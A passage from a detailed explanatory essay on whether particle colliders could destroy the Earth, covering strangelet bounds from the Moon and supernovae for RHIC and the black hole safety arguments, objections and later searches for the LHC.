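| Gold on iron, at RHIC energy | 2×10^17 | 2×10^11 | 1 (no limit) |

Jaffe and colleagues took 2×10^-11 most seriously because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and considered iron heavy enough to stand in for gold. They conceded that the Moon provides no limit if one assumes RHIC's exact circumstances and the worst possible distribution of speeds, but they called the speeds this required "bizarre".

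Kent replied that the limits could fail even without a strange assumption about speeds. If only collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets at a significant rate, every figure in the table is irrelevant, because the Moon contains too little gold. This is conceivable, since two gold nuclei contain 394 nucleons and two iron nuclei contain 112. Kent also questioned the panel's survival formula and the range of speed distributions it had tried, and even a ceiling of 2×10^-6 depended on these choices.

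### Collisions between cosmic rays

Dar and colleagues, working separately from the panel, wanted a bound that would hold even in the worst case. For the Moon, the worst case was the strongest form of the speed objection, in which strangelets form only in the middle of the fireball, at rest relative to the collision as a whole. Nearly all of these would survive at RHIC. On the Moon they would be moving at close to the speed of light, and the panel's formula gives each a chance of about e^-35,000 of surviving, so the Moon would be intact however many strangelets cosmic rays had made there.

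Under the same assumption, earlier experiments offered no reassurance. RHIC would need a century to match the number of lead collisions recorded by NA50, an experiment at CERN. But NA50 used a lower energy and a stationary target, so any strangelet from the middle of its fireballs would also have been moving fast.

Physicists expected strangelets to form mainly in the fast-moving debris, where most of the baryons are, so Dar and colleagues' assumption was deliberately pessimistic. They used the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space as a natural equivalent of a collider. If two cosmic rays have energies within about 10 per cent of each other and travel in nearly opposite directions, the products of their collision move at less than a tenth of the speed of light. Dar and colleagues counted only collisions at or above RHIC's energy between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold.

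Thin interstellar gas would stop a slow strangelet in about five million years, and the galaxy's magnetic field would keep it close to where it formed. When the surrounding gas collapsed into a star, the strangelet would end up inside and eventually consume it. This would release about 100 times the energy of a supernova's light and moving debris, which astronomers would notice.

The calculation starts from p, the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

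1. Over ten billion years, collisions in space would have left about 10^-41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun gathers its material from about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets on average.
3. The authors took a typical galaxy to have about 2.5×10^10 stars. If strangelets had been destroying them over ten billion years, the rate would be about 2.5×10^16 × p stars a year.
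4. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. They could not have overlooked a new kind of explosion that added half as many again, or 0.0025 a year.
5. So p must be below about 10^-19, and the risk over RHIC's 2×10^11 collisions is below 2×10^-8.

Strangelets might also destroy a star much more slowly than a supernova does. Dar and colleagues estimated about 130 years for a star like the Sun, but did not rely on that figure. If the process took more than about 300 years, many such stars would be burning at once and would together outshine the rest of the galaxy. This gives the same limit as long as the process takes no more than ten billion years. In the most pessimistic case, strangelets take ten billion years to consume the Earth and 100 times longer to consume a star. The limit is then 100 times weaker, or 2×10^-6 for ten years of RHIC.

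Jaffe and colleagues thought these assumptions were too cautious. They used iron instead of gold and the AGS's energy instead of RHIC's, and got an upper bound closer to 10^-21.

When the cautious method is applied to the LHC, the result depends heavily on which natural collisions count as equivalent to the collider's. The LHC's lead collisions have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold collisions. If strangelets form only above that higher energy, far fewer natural collisions count, and Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 53,000. The upper limit on the risk from ten years of lead collisions would then be about one in a thousand. Dar and colleagues advised improving the argument before the LHC ran, and noted that counting iron as equivalent to lead would widen the margin by about 11 orders of magnitude.

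The supernova bound had its own weakness because it assumes that a strangelet lasts for the millions of years a star takes to form. A strangelet that lived for longer than 10^-7 seconds but much less than millions of years could stop in the material around RHIC and start growing, while similar strangelets in space would decay harmlessly. Jaffe and colleagues credited this point to correspondence with Kent and with a W. Wagner, presumably the author of the 1999 letter. They accepted that the bound "evaporates" under these conditions.

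Kent found other ways the supernova bound could fail. Its strength depends on the cube of the speed below which a strangelet survives collisions. If that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the bound would be 1,000 times weaker. A strangelet in space might also absorb hydrogen and become harmless, while one on Earth might meet heavier nuclei and grow. Or the recoil from its decays might speed up the strangelet in space until it broke apart.

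A short lifetime would not affect the lunar bound, since a slow strangelet made on the Moon would have as much time to react as one made at RHIC. Both bounds would fail only if strangelets decayed within that range of lifetimes and also formed only in collisions between very heavy nuclei, or only in the middle of the fireball. Nothing observed in nature rules out that combination.

### Mistakes in reading the bounds

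Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this does not follow. RHIC would make 10^19 collisions in that time, and their bound allows p to be as high as 10^-19. At that value, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. The bound shows only that the Earth's destruction would be unlikely to come early in the 500 million years. Dar and colleagues' claim that running RHIC for five million years would be safe in the slow case has the same flaw.

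The first version of the Brookhaven review, from autumn 1999, contained a similar error. It described the supernova result as 10^8 times below the value required for RHIC's safety. Multiplying that result, 2×10^-8, by 10^8 gives a required value of two expected catastrophes in ten years, or one every five years.

That version also gave weaker lunar ceilings than the revised one, at about 2×10^-10, 10^-4 and 2×10^-5 for the cases in the first three rows of the table. The panel wrote that the last two still left "a comfortable margin of error", although the 10^-4 ceiling allowed up to about one chance in 10,000 of destroying the Earth.

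In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed that careful physicists had written this because they mistakenly thought the Moon's survival also excluded much smaller risks. The panel's early figures implied that if RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have encountered at least 10,000 of them. By the rule that underlies the cosmic-ray argument, the chance of getting none when N are expected is e^-N, or about 1 in 10^4343 for N = 10,000. The physicists may have assumed that such a small number would stay negligible after any correction.

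But a smaller risk at RHIC means a smaller N, and N is in the exponent. If r is the risk from RHIC and r₀ is the ceiling, the Moon's chance of survival is

e^(−r/r₀).

With a ceiling of 10^-4, a risk of one in 100 makes N equal to 100, and the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. A risk of one in 1,000 makes N equal to 10, and the Moon's chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. At a risk of one in 10,000, N is 1 and the Moon has a 37 per cent chance of survival, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size. To reject a risk with 95 per cent confidence, N must be about 3, which makes the ceiling about three times the printed value. The same correction raises the revised ceiling of 10^-5 to about 3×10^-5.

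After Kent's criticisms, the panel revised its review in May 2000. It recalculated the lunar ceilings, which came out about ten times lower, removed the remark about comfort, and said it would not try to decide what upper limit on the risk was acceptable. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quoted the original conclusion, that the disasters were excluded by "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The revised conclusion relied on arguments from established physical laws and cited the natural evidence as additional support. Kent believed that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

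Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled the weakest of the panel's upper bounds. He corrected the error in 2015 after Eric Johnson queried the figure.

### Falling back on theory

In its revised review, the panel stated that the natural evidence had never been central to its case and that theory alone excluded a dangerous strangelet at RHIC. It also replied that escaping a bound does not make the disaster more likely. This is right as far as it goes. Supposing that strangelets form only in the middle of the fireball explains why the Moon has survived, but gives no reason to think that strangelets form at all.

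These assumptions also conflict with theory. Strangelets should form mostly in the debris, where baryons are plentiful. Those that shed protons and neutrons should do so in under 10^-8 seconds, and the panel put 10^-7 seconds near the upper limit of its estimates. A heavier strangelet might last that long, but heavier ones are much harder to make. For RHIC to be dangerous, all of these predictions would have to be wrong, and so would the reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist.

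Nobody said how likely the theory was to be wrong. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who thought RHIC was safe, wrote in 1999 that "the word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". They looked to the natural evidence for reassurance, but the revised review later weakened that evidence. Kent warned against simply combining the theoretical argument with the one from natural evidence, because deriving the bounds from that evidence requires some of the same theory. If physicists were badly mistaken about how strangelets form, they could also be mistaken about how fast strangelets move and which collisions make them.

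The lunar bound is less exposed to this problem than the supernova bound because it has fewer steps. It assumes that iron behaves roughly like gold and that a small fraction of strangelets are slow. If both assumptions hold, the bound is good evidence against a large risk at RHIC, but not against a risk of one in 100,000. The panel's much smaller figure of 2×10^-35 comes from theory and particle yields, and holds only if the trend in those yields continues far beyond the measured range.

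Later in 2000 the Danish physicist Jes Madsen added to the theoretical case. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, Madsen found that light strangelets are extremely unstable, medium-sized ones must be positively charged, and heavy ones are difficult to make in a collision. A strangelet growing from a small size would therefore become positive and start to repel nuclei. The panel had listed this among the ways a runaway might stop, but could not calculate whether it would happen. Madsen's result is also a calculation about matter that nobody has observed, so it does not repair the cosmic-ray bounds.

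## Did the argument rule out dangerous black holes at the LHC?

In 1999 physicists could reassure Walter Wagner that no collider came near the energy needed to make a black hole. But in 2001, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, might make black holes under certain assumptions about gravity. CERN then needed a different reason to think the collider was safe. Its 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating immediately, and its 2008 review added a calculation by Giddings and Mangano of what would happen if they did not.

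### Why ordinary gravity is too weak

A black hole forms when energy is concentrated within a small enough radius. In general relativity that radius is R = 2GM/c², where M is the mass and G is Newton's constant. For a mass equivalent to the LHC's full 14 TeV, it is about 4×10^-50 metres. Quantum mechanics prevents the energy from being confined that tightly, because a particle of energy E spreads over a distance of about ħc/E, which at 14 TeV is about 10^-20 metres. The black hole's radius grows with energy while the quantum spread shrinks, and the two become equal at the Planck energy, about 10^16 TeV, which is nearly 10^15 times the LHC's energy.

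The 2001 calculations assumed that space has extra dimensions, curled up too small to see. Gravity obeys an inverse-square law because its influence spreads over a sphere whose area grows as the square of the distance. If it could also spread into extra dimensions of radius R_D, it would strengthen much more steeply at distances below R_D. Gravity would then be a strong force that only seems weak from far away. Giddings and Mangano count the total number of dimensions, D, with time included, so familiar spacetime has D = 4. The energy at which gravity becomes strong, M_D, is related to the Planck energy M_4 (in their convention about a fifth of the figure above) by

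M_4² / M_D² ≈ (M_D × R_D)^(D−4).

Bringing M_D down to 1 TeV requires two extra dimensions of about half a millimetre, three of about 3.6 nanometres, or four of about a hundredth of a nanometre, which is smaller than an atom. A single extra dimension would have to be so large that people would have noticed it, unless it is strongly curved, or "warped", as in a model Lisa Randall and Raman Sundrum proposed in 1999.

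Nobody has found evidence of extra dimensions, but if they exist and M_D is about 1 TeV, two quarks passing within roughly 10^-19 metres of each other could form a black hole. Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, one of the 2001 teams, predicted that the LHC might make as many as one black hole a second.

### Why it should vanish at once

Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes radiate at a temperature inversely proportional to their radius. A black hole made at the LHC would have a temperature above 10^15 degrees and would last about 10^-27 seconds. In *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008) compared how fast such a black hole would lose mass by radiating with how fast it could absorb matter. For a black hole of 10 TeV, the loss was at least 10^30 times faster in any number of dimensions.

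Nobody has seen a black hole evaporate through Hawking radiation. Known black holes have at least a few times the Sun's mass and are therefore far colder than the faint microwave glow that fills space, so they absorb more than they emit. Hawking's original derivation also has a recognised flaw, because it uses waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. Later derivations avoid those waves and reach the same result. Laboratory fluids that flow faster than sound have a horizon for sound waves, and theory predicts that this horizon emits sound in the same way. The physicist William Unruh, whose own work had raised doubts about the derivation, concluded that Hawking's result was "almost certainly right".

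A more general argument doesn't rely on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. The electron is stable because no lighter particle can carry away its electric charge. A black hole made by two quarks has only the conserved quantities the quarks had, such as charge, so no conservation law prevents it from turning back into quarks. Ellis and colleagues add that its decay rate should be directly related to its production rate, so if the LHC could make such black holes easily, they would also decay easily.

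The conservation argument shows that the black hole must decay, but not how quickly. Giddings and Mangano get a lifetime of 10^-27 seconds by noting that M_D is the only energy scale in the problem and that no other quantity is small enough to slow the decay. A theory with a very small quantity could give a longer lifetime, and one later objection used such a theory.

CERN's 2003 report concluded that black holes posed no risk because they would evaporate quickly. This was a good reason, but it was entirely theoretical, and it did not answer the speed objection to the cosmic-ray argument.

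### Stable, charged or neutral

If both arguments fail and the black holes last, many of them would be electrically charged, because most would form from pairs of quarks, which carry charge. Physicists understand well how charged particles lose energy in matter, and the loss depends on a particle's charge and speed, not on what is inside it. A black hole with one unit of charge would lose about 11 MeV per centimetre of Earth at Lorentz factors up to about 1,000, and more at higher speeds. Giddings and Mangano found that the Earth would stop such black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop them even above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make them, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.

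Koch and colleagues considered a black hole that keeps gaining charge from the matter it swallows and losing it again. Unless it loses charge much faster than it meets new particles, its effective charge would be at least 0.16 of an electron's. A charge of 0.04 of an electron's would be enough for the Sun to stop a black hole of about 1 TeV.

Only a stable black hole that loses its charge almost instantly escapes this test. It could do so through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the strong electric field near a small charged black hole creates pairs of particles and antiparticles, and the black hole absorbs the ones that cancel its charge. But this relies on nearly the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is right, the black hole evaporates; otherwise it probably keeps its charge, and the Sun's survival is evidence against such a black hole.

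A dangerous black hole would need Hawking radiation to fail, leaving it stable, and the Schwinger mechanism to work, leaving it neutral. The two mechanisms are related, which strengthens the case for safety. In the strangelet debate, dependence weakened the case, because the theoretical arguments were less independent than they looked. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which Hawking radiation fails and the Schwinger mechanism works. They noted that this might still be possible, because the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the horizon while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. So they assumed the worst, a stable and neutral black hole, and asked what it would do.

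### How fast it would grow inside the Earth

A neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth. It would typically travel about three million kilometres through rock before stopping. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore not evidence that such black holes are harmless. The danger, if any, would come from the few made at the LHC that were slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

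A trapped black hole would be thousands of times smaller than a proton, so it would rarely swallow anything by direct contact. Its gravity reaches further than that. When it drifts past an atom, it pulls on the nucleus while electric forces hold the nucleus in place, and if its pull is stronger it takes the nucleus with it. The distance at which this happens is the capture radius, and the black hole's mass M grows at the rate

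dM/dt = π × ρ × v × r²,

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the black hole's speed and r is the capture radius. Once r exceeds the size of an atom, whole atoms fall in together, and the black hole draws in matter much as a drain draws in water. The speed of sound then limits the flow.

In both stages, growth depends on how far the strong, higher-dimensional gravity extends. Beyond a crossover distance of about five or six times R_D, gravity has its ordinary strength. If that distance is smaller than an atom, most of the black hole's growth must come from ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for a microscopic mass.

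For every uncertain quantity, Giddings and Mangano chose the value that would make a black hole grow fastest in the Earth. They treated the planet as a fluid with no strength, let the black hole move at escape velocity and assumed that it kept everything it captured. For dense stars they made the opposite choices. The table therefore gives lower bounds on the times for the Earth and upper bounds on those for dense stars.

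| Total number of dimensions | Time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with the largest warped dimension allowed | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years at most (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years at most (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | about 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | more than 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

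With seven or more dimensions, stable black holes inside the Earth would grow too slowly to endanger it in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. With eight or more, a black hole would still weigh less than a million tonnes after 100 billion years. With seven, its growth would by then involve about 10 gigawatts of power, compared with the 40,000 gigawatts of heat that the Earth's interior already releases.

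The dangerous cases are those with five or six dimensions. The paper concedes that its bounds for these cases are "too short to provide comfortable constraints", and therefore uses evidence from stars instead.

### Stars dense enough to catch them

A white dwarf is what remains of a star like the Sun after its fuel runs out. It packs about the Sun's mass into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a cubic centimetre near the centre of a heavy one weighs more than 10 tonnes. Cosmic rays strike white dwarfs as they strike the Earth, but any black holes they made there would have to pass through far more matter.

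Giddings and Mangano again chose the unfavourable assumption. They supposed that the black hole absorbs every particle it hits, so it keeps all its momentum and slows down only because it gets heavier. To slow enough to be trapped, a six-dimensional black hole of 14 TeV must cross 6.5×10^15 grams of matter per square centimetre. There are 13×10^15 along the diameter of a white dwarf of the Sun's mass, and about 10^10 along the Earth's. A five-dimensional black hole must cross only about a tenth as much matter as a six-dimensional one. A seven-dimensional one must cross about three times as much, which requires a white dwarf of at least 1.1 solar masses.

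The star also needs a weak magnetic field, because in a strong one cosmic rays radiate away much of their energy before they reach the surface. The argument therefore relies on white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, more than 5,000 black holes of 14 TeV would come to rest in such a star in 10 million years. If the star had some chance of surviving one trapped black hole for long, it would still have to survive thousands of them.

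They named eight suitable stars, with masses between 0.97 and 1.25 times the Sun's. Four are only 100 to 150 million years old, and the other four are about 1 to 2.5 billion. Astronomers work out the ages from how far the stars have cooled. The oldest, WD2159-754, is also among the least certain cases, because a different measurement gives it a lower mass. But dangerous black holes in five or six dimensions would have destroyed any of the eight within a few thousand years of starting to collect in it, so the argument doesn't depend on any single star.

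The table covers particular models. To cover others, the paper uses only the crossover distance. If it is below about 20 nanometres, the Earth would outlast the Sun. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, a white dwarf would last no more than about 5 million years. Because these ranges overlap, any black hole that could destroy the Earth before the Sun dies would also destroy a white dwarf within about 5 million years. Near the crossover, accretion takes about 19,000 times longer in the Earth than in a white dwarf, so a process slow enough to leave a white dwarf intact for a billion years would need about 19 trillion years to consume the Earth.

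Neutron stars are denser still and would quickly stop these black holes, but their magnetic fields keep out most of the cosmic rays that would produce them. Giddings and Mangano proposed two other routes. In some pairs of stars, cosmic rays could hit the neutron star's companion and make neutral black holes, which the magnetic field would not deflect. Neutrinos from space could also make black holes directly on the neutron star. These routes depend on what cosmic rays are made of and on a neutrino flux that nobody had measured in 2008. In its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, an assessment of the 2008 review, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee accepted the white-dwarf argument for the LHC but said that the neutron-star argument still needed confirmation.

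### What the exclusion depends on

The committee wrote that the new work had replaced "highly plausible theoretical concepts" with "irrefutable observational data". The data are good, but turning a surviving star into a statement about black holes takes a fair amount of theory:

1. Cosmic rays and the LHC make black holes at the calculated rate, and the lightest black hole has at least three times the mass M_D.
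2. A fast black hole interacts with any quark or gluon that passes within about its own radius, so a white dwarf can stop it.
3. A slow black hole draws in matter by its gravity alone, and this follows the familiar law beyond the crossover distance.
4. Nothing holds back its growth in a star, such as outward pressure from radiation, that would not also protect the Earth.
5. Astronomers have the masses, magnetic fields and ages of at least some of the eight stars roughly right.

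The third assumption is well supported because it concerns matter far from the black hole, where physicists have tested the laws. The fifth needs to hold in only one of eight cases. As for the production rate, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) repeated the six-dimensional calculation with cosmic-ray measurements from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina. It found that a white dwarf would stop at least one black hole if M_D is below 7.3 TeV. Under the first assumption, the LHC could make a black hole only if M_D is below about 4.7 TeV.

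A white dwarf is better than the Earth at stopping black holes, but it is no larger. A billion years of cosmic rays hitting one produces about as many collisions as 20,000 LHC programmes, by the same count that gave 100,000 for the Earth. If black holes formed far more rarely than the theory predicts, perhaps once in 100,000 LHC programmes, the eight stars could easily have survived even if such black holes were dangerous. The exclusion is strong because theories that allow black holes at the LHC generally predict a great many. It is weaker for a rare process that no theory describes.

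Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they gave no probability of disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an analysis of how to assess unlikely catastrophes, uses their paper as a good example of limiting a risk through several separate arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails.

### Rössler's infinite distance

Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, argued in 2008 that Hawking radiation could not exist. In general relativity, the closer to a black hole's horizon outgoing light starts, the longer it takes to reach a distant observer, and this time grows without limit as the starting point approaches the horizon. Rössler concluded from this that the horizon is infinitely far away, so nothing could ever get out. Black holes made at the LHC would then be permanent,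 and he thought they might consume the Earth within years.

Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, and the physicist Domenico Giulini answered that Rössler had misunderstood the theory. They found his argument inconsistent and saw no logical link from it to collisions at the LHC. The time to reach a black hole's horizon is infinite by a distant clock, but the distance measured with rulers is finite. From twice the black hole's radius down to the horizon, it is about 2.3 times that radius. Hawking radiation also emerges from the region around the horizon, so it doesn't have to cross from the inside.

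Even if Rössler had been right, he would have refuted only the first argument for safety. Giddings and Mangano had already assumed that black holes never evaporate and are always neutral, so their argument from the survival of white dwarfs would still hold.

### Plaga's half-stable black holes

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised a more serious objection in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He pointed out that CERN's case covered black holes that evaporate at once and those that never radiate, but not those in between. He took his example from published work by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. In their version of the Randall–Sundrum model, a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it grows.

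Plaga calculated what one such black hole would do after the Earth captured it. Within a few thousandths of a second it would reach about a kilogram. By then it would be emitting 5×10^16 watts, equivalent to 12 megatonnes of TNT every second, and the pressure of this radiation would limit the inflow of matter. The black hole would stop growing but continue to convert about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into radiation each year. Its power would be about 1,300 times the rate at which heat now flows out of the planet. The same object at the centre of a white dwarf would add only about one ten-thousandth to the star's light, too little for astronomers to notice.

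If this were right, the fourth assumption would fail and the survival of white dwarfs would not be evidence of safety, because an object can ruin the Earth without destroying a star.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had overestimated the power by a factor of 10^23. Plaga's black hole has a radius of about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. By Hawking's formula, an object of that size emits about a tenth of a microwatt, and Plaga assumed that the black hole would emit less than Hawking predicted. Giddings and Mangano traced the error to a formula that relates power to mass in ordinary four-dimensional gravity, where a one-kilogram black hole would be about 10^20 times smaller.

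Plaga answered that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula on purpose, and that his critics were merely insisting on the standard theory. He did copy the formula correctly. But a sphere of that size would need a surface temperature of about 1.6 billion degrees to emit 5×10^16 watts, while Hawking's formula gives about 3,600 degrees. The model reaches that power only by matching two descriptions of the black hole at a point where they disagree about its size.

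Casadio and Harms knew about this mismatch. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), they and Fabi found that the radius in their model would jump by 19 powers of ten at the transition, and took this as a likely sign that the theory needed a better description there. They did not think the jump mattered for the LHC, because in their calculations a black hole either shrank from the start or grew briefly and then evaporated, long before reaching the transition.

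Plaga found that this result depends on a quantity called the critical mass, which the theory doesn't fix, being less than about 10,000 kilograms. By Casadio and colleagues' own formulas, this holds if the curvature of the extra dimension has a scale below about 12 to 15 thousandths of a millimetre, but experiments at the time allowed up to 44 thousandths. At that upper limit, a black hole would last about 0.3 seconds and need only 0.0006 seconds to start growing rapidly. Casadio and colleagues had therefore shown that growth was harmless over only part of the permitted range.

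Plaga's scenario has another difficulty, because a white dwarf would collect more than one black hole. At the rate Giddings and Mangano calculated for five dimensions, with only iron nuclei and only 14 TeV black holes, a billion-year-old white dwarf would hold about seven million. If each emitted as much power as Plaga supposed, their combined output would be several hundred times what the star gives off by cooling. Plaga suggested that the black holes might merge and said the question needed further study. His scenario is compatible with the observed white dwarfs only if nearly all the black holes merge.

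Koch and colleagues also considered black holes that radiate weakly, and argued that ordinary matter would stop those made by cosmic rays. The argument would count heavily against Plaga if the Earth or the Sun could stop them, since the Earth would already have been overheating for billions of years. It would not answer him if only dense stars could, because the black holes he describes leave such stars intact.

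### The lightest black holes

Plaga's other objection doesn't depend on his model, and Giddings and Mangano did not address it in their reply. They had assumed that a black hole has at least three times the mass M_D, because the usual description of black holes becomes unreliable below this. Plaga thought this assumption was reasonable for ordinary research but a poor choice for a safety argument. The LHC might make lighter objects, and nobody knows how they would behave. If they interacted less with matter, they might pass straight through a white dwarf.

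This objection reveals a gap in the argument. A slow black hole in the Earth would grow through its long-range gravity, which doesn't depend on its internal structure, but a fast one in a white dwarf would slow down through very close collisions with quarks and gluons, which do. So a physicist could be right about how the black hole would grow in the Earth but wrong about whether the white dwarf would stop it.

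We can estimate the size of the gap from Giddings and Mangano's formula, if it still roughly holds for these objects. Setting the black hole's mass to M_D, instead of three times M_D, raises the amount of matter needed to stop it in six dimensions by a factor of about 19. A white dwarf of the Sun's mass would then only just stop a black hole of 7 TeV, and none of the eight stars would stop one of 14 TeV. Giddings and Mangano considered 7 TeV a realistic maximum for the LHC and included higher masses as a precaution, so the exclusion still holds, but only barely. It would fail if the lighter objects also interacted more weakly than the formula predicts.

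Plaga proposed that CERN raise the LHC's energy in steps of about a factor of two and check the results for signs of danger before each increase. CERN had originally planned to start at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider. His advice makes sense for a hazard that nobody can calculate, but it would help only if physicists could detect a dangerous black hole before one had settled in the Earth.

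A black hole in this gap would be dangerous only if it were stable and neutral, which would contradict what physicists know about how such objects decay. The world would also need to have five or six dimensions, because with any other number the black hole would grow too slowly. The evidence from white dwarfs does not rule out this combination for the lightest black holes, so the case against it rests on theory, as it did in 2003.

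## Have the colliders' results settled it, and does the argument cover the next machine?

Brookhaven shut down RHIC on 6 February 2026, after 25 years. The collider had produced over 300 trillion collisions, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). That total includes proton runs, so it is not comparable with the 200 billion gold collisions that Jaffe and colleagues expected. The laboratory will rebuild RHIC to collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei.

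The LHC has collided protons at up to 13.6 TeV, slightly below its design energy. In January, MeteoWeb's *Il Cern verso il futuro super acceleratore da 16 miliardi* (2026) reported that CERN planned to stop it in June for the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade.

Neither machine has shown any sign of a strangelet or a black hole, but how much that rules out depends on what the detectors could have picked up.

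### Looking for strangelets at RHIC

In *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues examined 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions from the 2004 run of STAR, one of RHIC's detectors. They used two calorimeters, which measure the energy of whatever hits them, 18 metres to either side of the collision point. Magnets in front of the calorimeters deflect the ordinary charged fragments of the gold nuclei, so normally only neutrons arrive. A strangelet would be heavy for its charge, so the magnets would hardly bend its path and it could reach the calorimeters too.

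Head-on collisions leave few stray neutrons, so the team selected the head-on collisions that still sent more energy into the calorimeters than 39 neutrons would carry. A strangelet would deposit its energy around a single point, while a cluster of neutrons would spread it out. In simulations, the strangelet's shower was about 69 per cent as wide as the neutrons' shower. All the recorded showers were too wide to be strangelets.

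This means, with 90 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one head-on collision in two million made a neutral strangelet with a mass of 100 GeV, or roughly 100 baryons. For a mass of 30 GeV the limit is one in 145,000. These limits are much too loose to be a safety argument. Among 200 billion gold collisions, the most head-on 4 per cent would number eight billion, so a rate just below the limits would still produce thousands of strangelets. The Brookhaven panel had calculated a yield of about 10^-46 per collision for a negative strangelet of 20 baryons, and the search was about 40 orders of magnitude too insensitive to test that figure.

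The search could detect strangelets that lasted only a tenth of a billionth of a second. A dangerous one would have to last about 1,000 times longer, so it would not have decayed too soon to be detected, but it could have been too slow. The calorimeters recorded only what arrived within 70 nanoseconds of when light from the collision would have, which excluded anything slower than about 46 per cent of the speed of light. Abelev and colleagues searched the fast debris because in theory strangelets are more likely to form there, but at RHIC those strangelets would probably break up before they stopped. The negative result makes it less likely that RHIC produced any strangelets, but it does not directly test the case that worried Dar and colleagues, in which strangelets form at rest in the middle of the fireball.

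### Testing the furnace

Measurements of ordinary particles support more of the safety argument than the strangelet search does. By 2008 RHIC had measured the relative numbers of many kinds of particle, including the omega baryon, which contains three strange quarks and is about a thousand times rarer than the most common particles. Ellis and colleagues found that the numbers matched what a gas in thermal equilibrium would emit at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far hotter than the tens of billions of degrees that would be enough to break up a strangelet. The surplus of baryons over antibaryons was also smaller than in lower-energy experiments. They predicted that the LHC's fireballs would be at least as hot and have an even smaller surplus, which would make strangelets even rarer, and said that a thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for a first test.

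ALICE, the LHC detector designed for lead collisions, has since provided that test. Thermal models fit most of its yields with a temperature of about 156 MeV, or 1.8 trillion degrees, and almost no surplus of baryons over antibaryons. ALICE has also counted light nuclei, the closest ordinary equivalent of a strangelet. Each added nucleon cuts their yield by a factor of roughly 300. The Brookhaven panel had used a factor of 50, taken from the older AGS accelerator. Over the 18 added baryons in the panel's example, that difference would lower the predicted yield by another factor of about 10^14.

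The RHIC data also weakened the proposal that a slowly cooling fireball might distil a lump of strange quarks. The fireball expands at about half the speed of light and falls apart within 10^-23 seconds. The data also showed no characteristic difference between the production of particles containing strange quarks and those containing strange antiquarks. Ellis and colleagues stopped considering the mechanism for the LHC.

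Other RHIC results support the argument from the Moon's survival, which assumes that iron nuclei can stand in for gold and that some strangelets would be slow. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same thermal model described the results. The speeds of all the particles it measured were spread at least as widely as the panel had assumed. This is good evidence about ordinary particles, but it applies to strangelets only by analogy. Nobody has measured whether strange matter is stable or what charge it would carry, because nobody has had a sample to examine.

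### What the LHC's black hole searches assume

The CMS collaboration's *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) covers roughly 10^16 proton collisions (138 inverse femtobarns of data) at 13 TeV from 2016 to 2018. An evaporating black hole should produce a burst of energetic particles in all directions, and CMS found no excess of such bursts. In models with two, four or six large extra dimensions, it excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model, with 95 per cent confidence.

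These limits apply only to black holes that decay. ATLAS has used a similar amount of data to look for lighter "quantum" black holes, which would break up into a few particles, but that search also relies on detecting a decay. Even in the CMS model that leaves a stable remnant, the black hole is detectable only because it radiates first. The black hole in the safety debate, stable and neutral from the start, would leave the detector without producing that radiation, so the CMS result is not evidence against the case that Giddings and Mangano had to analyse.

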